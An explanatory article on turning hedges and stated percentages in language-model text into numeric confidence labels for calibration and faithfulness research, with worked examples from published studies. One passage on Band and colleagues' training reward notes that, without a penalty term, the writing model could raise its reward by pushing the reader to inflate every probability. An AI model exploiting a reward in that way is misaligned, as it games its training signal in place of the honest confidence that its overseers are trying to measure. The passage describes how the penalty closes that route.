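# Assigning confidence to generated claims from hedges and stated numbers

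## What a confidence label measures

Text from a language model usually carries some sign of how much to trust it. A sentence may give a percentage, hedge with "probably" or "I think", or state the claim flatly. To study whether readers can rely on these signs, researchers need to express them as numbers. For longer texts, they often use a second language model to split the text into single claims and give each claim a value between 0 and 1, called a confidence label. The model that assigns the label is the labeller (papers often call it the judge), and the model that produced the text is the writing model.

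Suppose a writing model answers a question about a bridge with this passage:

> The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937. It probably took about four years to build. I am 75% confident that its main span measures 1,600 metres.

A labeller should return something like this:

| Claim | Wording that sets the confidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937. | none, a flat statement | 1.0 |
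| The Golden Gate Bridge took about four years to build. | "probably" | about 0.7 |
| The main span of the Golden Gate Bridge measures 1,600 metres. | "75% confident" | 0.75 |

A labeller can copy a stated confidence of 0.75 from the text, but labelling "probably" as 0.7 requires a judgement about what English speakers mean by the word. Somebody else could defend 0.65 or 0.8.

Each row holds an atomic claim, a statement that asserts one checkable thing. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* that a single score for a long answer is too coarse, because the answer can mix accurate and inaccurate claims. They also require each claim to make sense on its own, so "it" in the passage becomes "the Golden Gate Bridge" in the table.

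A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "probably", that signals how sure the writer is. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a narrower definition. Its extraction prompt accepts only phrases that would fit into a sentence on any topic, such as "highly likely" or "doubt that", and excludes any that mention a date or a body of records. Under that rule, "as of my last update in 2023" is not a hedge, though many readers would take it as a warning.

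### Expressed confidence, intrinsic confidence and truth

A label stands for expressed confidence: how likely the claim is to be true, judging only by the way the text words it. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, call this quantity decisiveness. They define it as the probability an agent would assign to the claim being true, judging purely by the response:

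$$\mathrm{dec}(A; R, Q) = \Pr[A \text{ is true} \mid R, Q]$$

Here $A$ is the claim, $R$ the response and $Q$ the question that prompted it.

The word "purely" excludes the labeller's own knowledge of whether the claim is true. The main span of the Golden Gate Bridge is about 1,280 metres, but a labeller with that fact in its training data should still return 0.75. Similarly, an absurd claim with no hedge gets 1.0, and a textbook fact introduced by "I have a vague feeling that" gets a low label. The label also depends on the agent judging the text. Yona and colleagues regard decisiveness as subjective and borrow from linguistic work on veridicality (roughly, how far a text presents something as real), so their definition allows two readers to give the same sentence different numbers.

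Taken literally, the definition is incomplete, because a reader whom chatbots have misled before would not assign probability 1 to anything a chatbot states flatly. To reach 1.0, the agent has to ignore its experience with the source as well as its knowledge of bridges.

Intrinsic confidence is how sure the writing model itself is. The wording may not reveal it, so researchers usually estimate it by putting the same question to the model again and checking whether the answers agree. Yona and colleagues sampled 20 further answers per question and computed

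$$\mathrm{conf}_M(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[A \text{ contradicts } A_i]$$

where $M$ is the writing model, $k$ is the number of extra answers, $A_i$ is the claim in the $i$-th of them, and the term in the sum is 1 for a contradiction and 0 otherwise. If 12 of 20 new answers give the bridge a different main span, the intrinsic confidence is 0.4. Counting contradictions is deliberately lenient. A model that sometimes gives Barack Obama's birthplace as "Hawaii" and sometimes as "Honolulu, Hawaii" is not wavering, and a test that required the answers to be equivalent would score it as if it were.

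The claim about the main span is false, with an expressed confidence of 0.75 and, in this invented case, an intrinsic confidence of 0.4. Researchers can compare labels with the truth over many claims to test calibration, or with intrinsic confidence to test faithfulness. The term faithfulness comes from Yona and colleagues, who score it for a response as 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence over its claims.

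In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) prefer faithfulness, where hedges match the model's actual confidence, to calibration, where they match its accuracy. They give two reasons. First, a model that cannot tell its true answers from its false ones can only become calibrated by hedging all of them equally, which makes the hedges useless. Second, they imagine a model trained on conspiracy channels that has become very confident of a falsehood. Calibration would require it to hedge heavily, which would misrepresent its confidence. One objection is that a reader who acts on the falsehood gains nothing from an accurate report of the model's confidence. Yona, Geva and Matias accept that these errors remain, call them "honest mistakes", and think that only giving the model more knowledge will remove them. Measuring either faithfulness or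 calibration requires a label for expressed confidence.

### Calibration and the need for numbers

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual example: out of 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. They studied classifiers, such as networks that sort images into categories. A classifier outputs a probability with each category, and that probability can be compared directly with the outcome.

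Generated prose rarely states confidence as a number. When Yona and colleagues asked five Gemini and GPT models factual questions with an ordinary prompt, the answers contained no expressions of uncertainty. Prompts that requested hedging produced phrases like "I'm not certain, but I believe". In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to include confidence statements in whole paragraphs. Even then, the model used both numbers, as in "I estimate a 30% chance of", and words, as in "I am certain that". A phrase like "I am certain that" needs a confidence label before it can be used in a calibration calculation.

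The standard summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Perfect calibration is a condition on every possible confidence value, and no finite sample has enough cases at each value to check it. Guo and colleagues therefore group predictions into bins of similar confidence and take a weighted average of the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

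For labelled claims the symbols mean the following:

- $n$ is the total number of claims, and $M$ is the number of bins, all of equal width.
- $B_m$ is the set of claims whose labels lie above $(m-1)/M$ and no higher than $m/M$, and $|B_m|$ is how many there are.
- $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of those claims that are true.
- $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average label.

In an example with 100 claims and ten bins, 60 claims are flat statements labelled 1.0. Of these, 45 are true, so the gap between label and accuracy is 0.25. The other 40 say "probably" and are labelled 0.7. Of these, 28 are true, so there is no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.15. If the labeller had read "probably" as 0.9, the ECE for the same text and the same facts would have been 0.23.

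Guo and colleagues define the bins so that a value of exactly 0 falls in none of them. This never matters for a classifier's top category, whose probability is always above zero. But a labeller can reasonably return 0 for "there is no chance that", so anyone applying the formula to text has to choose a bin for those claims.

Labels can also have a low ECE and still be useless. Yona, Geva and Matias give the example of assigning a score of 0.6 to every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time. The score is perfectly calibrated but lacks what they call discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A writing model that put "probably" in front of every claim could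 have a low ECE, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

Band and colleagues define calibration for prose without labelling claims. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text go on to make calibrated forecasts about related questions. In their example, a doctor reads a generated clinical note and then puts 20% on one condition and 80% on another. The doctor's forecasts should match how often each condition turns out to be present. This definition has the advantage of measuring what readers take away, including from sentences that spread probability over several diagnoses. But it loses detail that claim-level labels keep, because a poor forecast does not identify the sentence responsible for it.

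### From hedge detection to a continuous score

Early work on hedging had a much simpler target. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes a competition in which programs had to sort sentences into factual and uncertain. Linguists had marked the cues for uncertainty in biology papers and Wikipedia paragraphs: auxiliaries like "may", verbs like "suggest", adjectives like "likely", the conjunction "or", and longer expressions such as "raises the question of", in which no single word is speculative. A sentence with even one cue counted as uncertain. In the test data, 790 of 5,003 biology sentences and 2,234 of 9,634 Wikipedia sentences were uncertain.

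The scheme does not distinguish degrees of uncertainty, so "probable" and "unsure" put a sentence in the same class. The annotators had to find the smallest unit that determined a hedge's strength, but they did not have to label the strength itself. In a companion task on the biology papers, programs had to mark the words each cue applies to, because a sentence can contain a fact in one clause and speculation in the next.

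In the Wikipedia text, the organisers wanted to identify what the encyclopedia's editors call weasel words, which make a claim sound important while leaving it vague or unsourced. Their list of typical cues therefore included "most", "excellent" and "obviously", even though "obviously" expresses certainty. These labels record whether an editor should rewrite the sentence, which overlaps only partly with whether the sentence expresses doubt.

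The two-way decision was also hard for the programs of the time. Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024) report in *You Should Probably Read This* that the best entry on the Wikipedia data in 2010 had an F1 score of 60.2 out of 100. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that really are uncertain with the share of uncertain sentences that the program flags. Their own small neural network reached 70.24. The task is difficult partly because hedge words can appear in a sentence without making it uncertain.

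Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, took up the same question for generated text and used three levels. Human annotators read answers to trivia questions from BlenderBot, a chatbot, and marked whether each answer admitted not knowing, expressed uncertainty or was confident. They judged correctness separately. The lower two levels were hard to tell apart because many answers had the form "I don't know, but I know that...". The chatbot's settings made this worse by requiring every answer to have at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), which ruled out a plain "I don't know". Mielke and colleagues eventually merged these two levels, leaving only confident and not confident.

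A classifier trained on 2,000 annotated examples made that split well. Humans agreed with 90% of its "confident" labels, and it found 97% of the answers that humans judged confident. The human judgements also contained mistakes, such as when all three annotators rated an answer about a whetstone as uncertain although it expressed no doubt.

Two levels were enough to show that the chatbot was severely overconfident. It answered 29.45% of the questions confidently, and only 14% of those answers were correct. But categories like these allow only a coarse comparison. The label "not confident" doesn't specify an expected accuracy, so ECE can't be calculated from the gap between expected and actual accuracy.

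Yona and colleagues objected to the two-way split because it treats "I'm almost sure" and "I have no idea" alike. They replaced it with a score from 0 to 1, obtained by prompting a language model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a scale of 0 to 100 and several scoring models instead of one, so that the quirks of individual models average out. A continuous score can separate "almost certain" from "likely" and can be placed on the same scale as a stated percentage. Labelling is also much harder, because the labeller must correctly judge how far apart two phrases are.

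### Scores that come from asking the model

Much of the research on the calibration of atomic claims estimates the model's intrinsic confidence, not the confidence expressed in the answer's wording. Zhang and colleagues split long answers into claims, as a labeller of expressed confidence would, but then obtain a new confidence score for each claim. In one method, they ask the model that wrote the answer whether the claim is true and take the probability it gives to the word "True". In another, they ask for a rating from 0 to 10. In others, they generate 20 more answers to the original question and count how many support the claim.

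The prompts show that the two tasks are very different. Zhang and colleagues tell the model to judge a statement "based on your internal knowledge". The prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* forbids outside or prior knowledge and allows only the linguistic cues in the sentence. The sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1927" is false but has no hedges, so a well-informed model should return something near 0 under the first prompt and near 1 under the second.

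The meaning of a reported ECE depends on which kind of confidence number it was computed from. On biographies written by Llama 3 8B, the five methods that Zhang and colleagues tested gave ECE values from 10.0% to 37.4%, all for the same model and task. None of those figures measures whether a reader could trust the biographies' hedges. The kind of number also affects how carefully a program has to split the text into claims. If the splitter drops a "probably" when it turns a sentence into a claim, a method that asks the model about the bare claim still has what it needs, but a labeller of expressed confidence will score the claim as a flat statement.

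## Splitting a text into claims and keeping each hedge with its claim

To keep a hedge such as "probably" with its claim, a program has to decide where each claim begins and ends and which claims the hedge covers. It outputs a list of claims, each with the words that qualify it.

Band and colleagues split text into claims by following FActScore, a test of factual accuracy that Min and colleagues published in 2023. FActScore breaks a biography into claims, checks each against Wikipedia and reports the share that are correct. Band and colleagues generated biographies of 500 people and prompted Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, to split the biographies into claims, remove the subjective ones and check the rest against Wikipedia passages. They then pooled the claims from all the biographies to calculate accuracy and ECE.

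The filter for subjective claims matters for calibration because a model can express high confidence in claims that nobody can check. Biographies generated by Band and colleagues' model use "certain" for the claims that the racing-car designer Rory Byrne had "a profound impact" on Formula 1 and that the South Korean performer Uee is talented. If the filter misses such claims, they enter the calculation with labels near 1.0. The program has to split sentences into claims before filtering, because removing whole sentences would also remove checkable claims. The sentence about Uee's talent, for example, also contains the claim that she is an actress.

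Pooling gives a vague claim as much weight as a precise one. An intermediate version of Band and colleagues' model was 44.5% accurate on the biographies, compared with 39.9% for a version of Llama 2 they had trained to be factual. They were surprised by the difference and attribute it to less precise claims that were still objective and correct.

### One prompt or two

Yona and colleagues use a single prompt, with which the labeller reads a question and an answer and returns each claim with a score. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the answer begins with "I think" and names the episode of the television series *Criminal Minds* in which a character called JJ becomes a profiler. The extracted claim omits "I think" and has a score of 0.8 instead. Because the labeller extracts and scores claims in one step, the hedge can't get lost in between. But when a score is wrong, the output doesn't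 show whether the labeller picked the wrong hedge or misjudged the right one.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) uses one prompt to have Gemini 2.0 Flash list the claims in a response, and a second to have it score how decisively they are worded. In the paper's example, "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" yields one claim about his profession and one about his birth year. Neither claim contains "possibly", so the second prompt also needs the original response.

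It also has to score the claims separately. The main text of *MetaFaith* describes a score for each claim, while its appendix describes a score for each response. The two are equivalent if a response makes only one claim. For the Obama sentence, a single score would make either his profession look doubtful or his birth year look too certain.

Band and colleagues used two prompts in a separate test based on trivia and science questions. The first produces a list of the possible answers that a paragraph gives to a question. The second contains the question, the paragraph and the list, and produces a probability for each answer. The list has only bare answers, but the hedges are still available in the paragraph.

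A two-step design lets researchers correct the list of claims before scoring and try several scoring methods on the same list. It is hard to say whether it also gives better labels. Liu and colleagues found that their setup agreed with human ratings better than Yona and colleagues' original one, but they also changed the scoring instructions. In either design, a researcher could ask for each claim's hedge in an extra column, which would make wrongly attached hedges easy to spot.

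Some responses contain no claim at all, such as "I don't know which episode you're referring to," and evaluations treat them differently. Yona and colleagues return an empty claim with a score of 1.0 and leave such answers out of their results. In Band and colleagues' question test, a paragraph that offers no answer counts as wrong with a confidence of 1, which carries the largest possible calibration penalty.

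### Separating the hedge from the claim

A program can delete "I think" from a sentence and keep the rest as the claim. "It's unlikely that JJ becomes a profiler in episode 3" is harder to split, because "unlikely" expresses both doubt and a leaning towards the opposite. The program could return the claim with a low confidence label, or its negation with a high one.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, chose the first option. They adapted Yona and colleagues' one-step prompt for models they had trained to use phrases like "unlikely" and "almost impossible". In their examples, "unlikely that" gives the positive claim a score of 0.3, and "almost impossible that" gives it 0.2. They keep a negation only when it belongs to the claim, so "I am certain that JJ is not a profiler for the entire series" becomes a negative claim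 with a score of 1.0.

Recording a doubted statement as a positive claim with low confidence, rather than as a negative claim with high confidence, affects accuracy more directly than calibration. Suppose a text calls something almost impossible, and it is false. The positive claim, labeled 0.2, counts as an error in the accuracy figure, although the text correctly expressed doubt. The negative claim, labeled 0.8, counts as correct. The gap between label and truth is 0.2 in both cases.

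Every later step has to follow the chosen convention. Eikema and colleagues also use a model to check whether two answers contradict each other, and they warn that such a model can wrongly classify "almost impossible" as contradicting the claim the phrase qualifies. They therefore instruct the model to remove the hedges first, without replacing them with "not".

### One hedge over several claims

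The Byrne biography shows how much a splitter has to decide. These are some of its hedges, with the claims that a splitter could put under each:

| Hedge | Claims about Rory Byrne |
|---|---|
| "with 75% confidence" | He was a chief designer for Ferrari. He was a chief designer for McLaren. |
| "with 50% likelihood" | He designed cars for Williams. He designed cars for Benetton. He designed cars for Lotus. |
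| "uncertain whether" | He was born in Ireland. He was born in Scotland. |
| "with 90% confidence" | He won multiple design awards. He won the Loeb Award. |
| "I am certain that" | None, once the filter has removed the "profound impact". |

The obvious way to label the first row is to copy 0.75 to both claims. But if the 75% applies to the whole statement, it is the probability that Byrne worked for both teams. Write $F$ for the Ferrari claim and $M$ for the McLaren claim. The probability of $F$ includes the cases where both are true and the cases where only $F$ is:

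$$P(F) = P(F \wedge M) + P(F \wedge \neg M) \geq P(F \wedge M) = 0.75$$

The same holds for $M$, so 0.75 is only a lower bound for each part. The two probabilities also add up to at most 1.75, because the probability that at least one of the claims is true, $P(F) + P(M) - 0.75$, can't exceed 1. If the Ferrari claim were certain, the McLaren claim would have a probability of 0.75. If the two claims were independent and equally likely, each would have a probability of $\sqrt{0.75}$, or about 0.87. Copying 0.75 to both is right only if the claims are always true or false together.

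The bound gets looser as the list gets longer. If a sentence lists three teams with "50% likelihood", and the teams are independent and equally likely, each claim has a probability of about 0.79. The bound also applies to anything else that follows from the sentence. "Byrne worked for Ferrari" follows from "Byrne was a chief designer for Ferrari", so it must be at least as probable. The more finely a program splits a sentence, the further the copied number can fall below the confidence the sentence implies for each claim.

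Giving each claim the confidence stated for its whole sentence can make a well-calibrated writing model look underconfident. Suppose a model writes 100 sentences at 75% confidence, each joining two independent, equally likely claims, and 75 of the sentences are true as a whole. About 173 of the 200 separate claims will then be true, an accuracy of about 0.87. If each claim is labelled 0.75, the ECE is about 0.12, even though the model's percentages were right for the whole sentences.

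The sentence could also mean 75% for each team, in which case copying the number is correct. The biography's phrase "teams like Ferrari and McLaren" could also be a loose way of describing top teams.

Band and colleagues' training method leaves unclear whether a percentage in a sentence with two claims applies to each claim or to both together. They had Claude summarise eight drafts on the same topic, with confidence statements based on how often each claim occurred, and trained the model on the summaries. In such a summary, 75% could mean that six of the eight drafts named both teams, or that each team appeared in six drafts but not always the same six. A splitter can at least record that two claims came from one hedged sentence, so that researchers can test whether their results depend on which reading they use.

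Byrne was chief designer at Ferrari but never at McLaren. As a single claim, the sentence is false and has a confidence label of 0.75. Splitting it gives credit for the correct half.

The birthplace sentence is different because Byrne can't have been born in both Ireland and Scotland, so the labels on its two claims can add up to at most 1. If the wording allows no other birthplace, 0.5 each is a natural choice. Yona and colleagues formally exclude doubt expressed by naming alternatives, but an example in their prompt splits "either the first or second episode" into two claims and gives the first a score of 0.5.

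A splitter could also return a single claim, that Byrne was born in Ireland or Scotland. The biography seems to take this for granted, so the label would be close to 1.0. Byrne was born in South Africa, so the single claim is a confident error, while splitting it into two rival claims gives two errors, each labelled 0.5. Splitting also limits the accuracy a text can reach, because at least one of two rival claims must be false.

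### Several hedges for one claim

A claim can also have more than one hedge. In Yona and colleagues' example, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure", both hedges apply to the birth year. The labeller needs to judge the whole wording at once, because the two phrases probably describe the same doubt. If the labeller instead gave "I think" 0.8 and "I'm not sure" 0.5 and multiplied them to get 0.4, it would count that doubt twice.

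A hedge's position doesn't reliably show which claim it covers. In Band and colleagues' examples, a biography of the drug trafficker Griselda Blanco uses "fairly certain" for the claim that she was involved in cocaine trafficking and organised crime, followed by "uncertain about the specifics of her operations". The second hedge is in the same position as "but I'm not sure" in the sentence about Obama, but it concerns details that the biography never gives, so it shouldn't lower the label for the trafficking claim.

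Sometimes the qualifying words are in the next sentence. When asked which gene is most commonly mutated in Tay-Sachs disease, Band and colleagues' model first answers "either the HEXA gene or the GAA gene", then gives HEXA 70% and GAA 30% in the following sentence. A program that handled each sentence separately could list HEXA twice, once at 0.5 and once at 0.7. In another answer, *Treasure Island* is the "most likely" solution to a question, and the next sentence puts it at 75%. In both cases the second sentence makes the first more precise, so it seems reasonable to merge the duplicates and keep the stated number.

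The Blanco biography is harder to label because it makes the same claim, that she was a drug lord, with two degrees of confidence. The first sentence uses "I believe" for the claim that she was a Colombian drug lord, and the last uses "certain" for the claim that she was a notorious one. Expressed confidence depends on the whole response, so the claim should have one label. A splitter that keeps both copies counts the claim twice, and one that removes duplicates has to choose between the hedges. The later hedge is stronger, but it may be only a stock ending, since the model closes many of its paragraphs with something it is "certain" of.

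### Doubt attributed to other people

The Blanco biography also mentions her "alleged involvement in numerous murders". "Alleged" attributes the accusation to other people and leaves open whether the writer believes it. A careful splitter would return the claim that people alleged her involvement in numerous murders. A splitter that drops "alleged" turns the accusation into a statement of fact, and the fact-checker looks for evidence of the murders instead of the allegations.

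The same phrase appears in a sentence about Blanco's nickname, the "Black Widow", and the reasons for it, which is given with "75% confidence". The 75% covers the explanation as a whole, so it should not be read as a 75% chance that she was involved in murders.

A text can also name its source. Eikema and colleagues give an example of an answer that names a film's director "according to IMDb" (an online film database) and then adds that the writer can't confirm this with absolute certainty. The reference to IMDb might make a reader more confident, while the disclaimer is an ordinary hedge. A label for the film claim should reflect both, so the splitter has to pass both on with the claim.

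### How accurately programs find hedges

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* uses the sentence as its unit, so it does not need to divide a hedge among claims. spaCy, a standard language-processing program, splits each response into sentences, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lists the hedges in each sentence. The researchers discard any sentence with more than one hedge.

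They annotated 300 samples by hand to check the extraction and found that 97% of the phrases the model returned were hedges (a precision of 0.97) and that it missed none (a recall of 1.0). Even if every sample contained a hedge, a sample of this size couldn't rule out a miss rate of about 1%. Still, the result suggests that current models can find explicit hedges reliably, at least in text like this.

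The text was fairly easy to work with, because the researchers had instructed the writing models to use at most one hedge per sentence. They defend the instruction by comparing how many hedges models use with and without it. Band and colleagues' model, which has learned to hedge throughout, often uses two per sentence. Discarding sentences with two hedges, such as "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure", could also bias a sample, because they probably express more doubt than most.

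Finding a hedge is also easier than deciding which claim it belongs to. Other tests of these labellers provide little evidence of how well they make that decision. Yona and colleagues worked with short answers that typically make one claim, and at least 98% of the answers that Eikema and colleagues sampled contain only one. Liu and colleagues tested 800 texts of various lengths but compared scores for whole texts. A labeller could do well on all of these tests and still attach the wrong hedge to a claim in a passage like the Byrne biography.

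## Extracting stated numbers

To extract a stated number, a labeller has to find it, convert it to a value between 0 and 1, and attach it to the right claim.

Extracting a stated number is trivial when researchers control the format. The prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tells a model to end with the marker "Confidence:" and an integer from 0 to 100, which a program then reads and divides by 100. The model may still not follow the format, so *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) separates the question of whether a model gives a readable number from whether that number is calibrated. Extraction is harder in ordinary prose, which has no marker and may express the number as odds, a fraction or a range.

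### A rule for each kind of expression

| Expression | Example | Rule | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "with 75% confidence" | Divide by 100 | 0.75 |
| Fraction | "a one in four chance" | Divide the first number by the second | 0.25 |
| Odds in favour | "three to one that" | Divide the first number by the sum of both | 0.75 |
| Odds against | "three to one against" | Divide the second number by the sum of both | 0.25 |
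| Range | "a 60–80% chance" | Take the midpoint and record both ends | 0.7 |
| Open range | "at least 90% sure" | Treat it as a range that ends at 100% | 0.95 |
| "Fifty-fifty" | "it's fifty-fifty whether" | Use one half | 0.5 |

Odds and fractions are easy to confuse, and people often use the word "odds" for both. "One in four" is a probability of 0.25, but odds of "one to four" are a probability of 0.2.

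Labelling a range with its midpoint is only a convention. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of what words and numbers convey, cites a principle from the psychologists Budescu and Wallsten that an estimate should be only as precise as the outcome allows. A forecaster who can't justify "70%" may stay credible by giving "60–80%". Both expressions get a label of 0.7, so the difference in precision is lost. If the labeller also records the ends of each range, researchers can recalculate the ECE with all the low ends and again with all the high ends to check whether their conclusion holds.

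"Fifty-fifty" means a probability of exactly 0.5 when there are two possibilities. In casual use it can also mean "I don't know", and then 0.5 is too high for a claim with many alternatives, such as that a particular person directed a film.

### Numbers that mislead a labeller

A percentage can be part of the claim. "30% of patients relapse within a year" has no hedge, so its label is 1.0, and the 30% has to stay in the claim because the fact-checker needs it. In "I am 80% confident that 30% of patients relapse within a year", the 80% is the stated confidence and the 30% is part of the claim.

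A number attached to a word like "chance" or "confidence" isn't always the writer's confidence in a claim. If both parents carry a mutation for Tay-Sachs disease, each child has a 25% chance of having it. The 25% is a fact about inheritance, so a text that states it without a hedge gets a confidence of 1.0. The 95% in "95% confidence interval" also describes a statistic, not the writer's belief. A useful test is whether a better-informed writer would change the number. Knowing more genetics wouldn't change the 25%, but it would change a 70% guess about which gene causes the disease.

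A number can also apply to the negation of a claim. If a text says "There is a 20% chance that the gene is not HEXA", the labeller should give the HEXA claim 0.8 rather than 0.2. Negated numbers are easier to handle than negated hedges because the probabilities of a claim and its negation add to 1. Similarly, "There is a 10% chance that I'm wrong" gives the claim 0.9. But the 20% in the first example covers all other genes together, so the labeller can't assign it to one of them unless the text rules out the rest.

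Finally, a number may come with a hedge, which often adds nothing. The model that Band and colleagues trained writes "I believe" before 50%, 75% and 90% alike, so the labeller can copy the number. Another of its answers is harder to label because the number and the hedge seem to conflict. Asked which GTPases (enzymes that act as switches in cells) amino acids need to activate the protein complex mTORC1, the model puts 70% on mTORC1 itself, 20% on Rheb and 10% on Rag GTPases. In the next sentence, it writes "I believe" before the claim that amino acids activate mTORC1 by binding to Rag GTPases.

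The 10% is a direct answer to the question, so 0.1 is the better label for the claim that Rag GTPases are the required type. The sentence about binding makes a separate claim, with its own hedge. Because Rag GTPases are the correct answer, a label of 0.1 makes the claim seriously underconfident when calibration is measured, which a label based on "I believe" would have hidden.

### ExtractAnswers and ForecastProbs

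Band and colleagues call the two steps of their question test, listing the answers and giving each a probability, ExtractAnswers and ForecastProbs. For a question $x$ and a paragraph $z$, they are

$$\mathrm{ExtractAnswers}(x, z) = \{y_1, \dots, y_k\}, \qquad \mathrm{ForecastProbs}(x, z, y_i) \in [0, 1]$$

where $y_1$ to $y_k$ are the answers that the paragraph offers. Any other answer gets a probability of 0.

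The Tay-Sachs paragraph, which names the HEXA and GAA genes, goes through these steps:

1. ExtractAnswers returns HEXA and GAA. It ignores the paragraph's other claims, such as which enzyme each gene encodes, because they don't answer the question.
2. ForecastProbs returns 0.7 for HEXA and 0.3 for GAA.
3. The evaluation keeps the answer with the highest probability, HEXA at 0.7.
4. A model compares HEXA with the reference answer and finds that they match, so the paragraph enters the ECE calculation as a correct answer with a confidence of 0.7.

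The second step needs the question as well as the paragraph. Taken literally, the paragraph gives "a 70% likelihood that the HEXA gene is mutated". The question is which gene is most commonly mutated in the disease. Without it, the 70% can't be interpreted as the probability that HEXA is the correct answer.

This test never uses the 0.3 for GAA. An evaluation of single claims would use both numbers, with a true claim labelled 0.7 and a false one labelled 0.3.

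Band and colleagues built two versions of the reader. For evaluation, they prompted Claude 2 to do both steps. Training required far more readings, so they trained two smaller models to imitate Claude, one for each step. They argue that smaller models can learn to do this because reading "is not a fundamentally hard task" and, when a paragraph lists answers with percentages, only requires extracting them.

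### When the numbers do not add up to 1

The smaller reader gives each answer a probability separately, so nothing forces the total to be 1. Band and colleagues dealt with this through the reward that they used to train the writing model. Leaving out a constant, it is

$$R = \log p_y - \lambda\,\Bigl|1 - \sum_{y'} p_{y'}\Bigr|$$

where $p_{y'}$ is the reader's probability for answer $y'$, $y$ is the correct answer, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the writing model could earn more by getting the reader to raise every probability. Doubling probabilities that add up to 1 would increase the first term by $\log 2$, or about 0.69, at a cost of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ that would still pay. Band and colleagues prove that any $\lambda$ above 1 removes the incentive, and they used 5. For the Tay-Sachs paragraph, readings of 0.7 and 0.3 give a reward of about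 −0.36. If the reader had returned 0.7 and 0.4, the reward would have been about −0.86.

The penalty reportedly worked, but it changes what the writing model produces. A labeller usually receives a finished text, so it needs rules for handling incorrect totals.

If the total is below 1, the labeller should not rescale the numbers, because the remainder belongs to answers that the text doesn't name. In the *Treasure Island* paragraph, the model gives three books 75%, 15% and 5%, and puts the last 5% on "another book". The labeller can't check "another book" and drops it, which leaves a total of 0.95. Rescaling to 1 would raise the label for *Treasure Island* from 0.75 to 0.79, which the model never wrote.

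A total above 1 may not be an error, because the answers may overlap. For example, "80% that she is an actress and 60% that she is a singer" is consistent. Probabilities that total exactly 1 can still be inconsistent. Asked what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, Band and colleagues' model gives the Maxim gun 50%, the silencer 25% and the machine gun 25%. The Maxim gun is a machine gun, so "a machine gun" should have at least 50%.

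Sometimes the probabilities stated for mutually exclusive claims add up to more than 100%, such as 70% for HEXA and 40% for GAA. For claim labels, it seems best to copy both numbers unchanged, because the inconsistency is the writing model's mistake and correcting it would hide some of the miscalibration that researchers want to measure. A test that needs a proper probability distribution can instead divide each number by their total, which gives 0.64 and 0.36.

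### How accurately models copy numbers

Band and colleagues say that extracting percentages is a simple task that large models perform well, but they give no accuracy figure for it. They compared Claude's readings with crowdworkers' readings, but on paragraphs that mix numbers with hedges, so the comparison can't isolate errors in copying numbers. Nobody else seems to have published an accuracy figure either.

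The recruitment of crowdworkers suggests some caution. The first qualifying test used an example chosen to be unambiguous, yet only 32 of 117 workers gave the expected output. Workers had to judge correctness as well as confidence for three paragraphs, so misread numbers may not explain many of the failures.

The closest measurement is of claim extraction, the step before copying. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a manual check of 50 examples that found extraction errors in under 8–12% of claims. These errors include claims that contain two assertions, where a correctly copied number could still be attached to the wrong one.

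Researchers could measure copying accuracy with little effort by writing passages with known numbers, including the misleading cases above, and counting the mistakes. A program can also check that every copied label matches a number in the text. This would catch invented numbers, but not real ones attached to the wrong claim.

### A few favourite values

Models could state any percentage, but they use very few. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. Across the dataset, the model used only eight values, from 60% to 98%, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. They saw the same behaviour on three other datasets and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

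*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and its three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68.4% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those.

Both studies asked for a number alongside a short answer, which differs slightly from finding numbers in prose. Band and colleagues' examples suggest that numbers in prose are no more varied. The three biographies they print contain eight stated confidences: four of 75%, three of 50% and one of 90%. Their training method may partly explain this, because counts out of eight drafts allow few distinct values.

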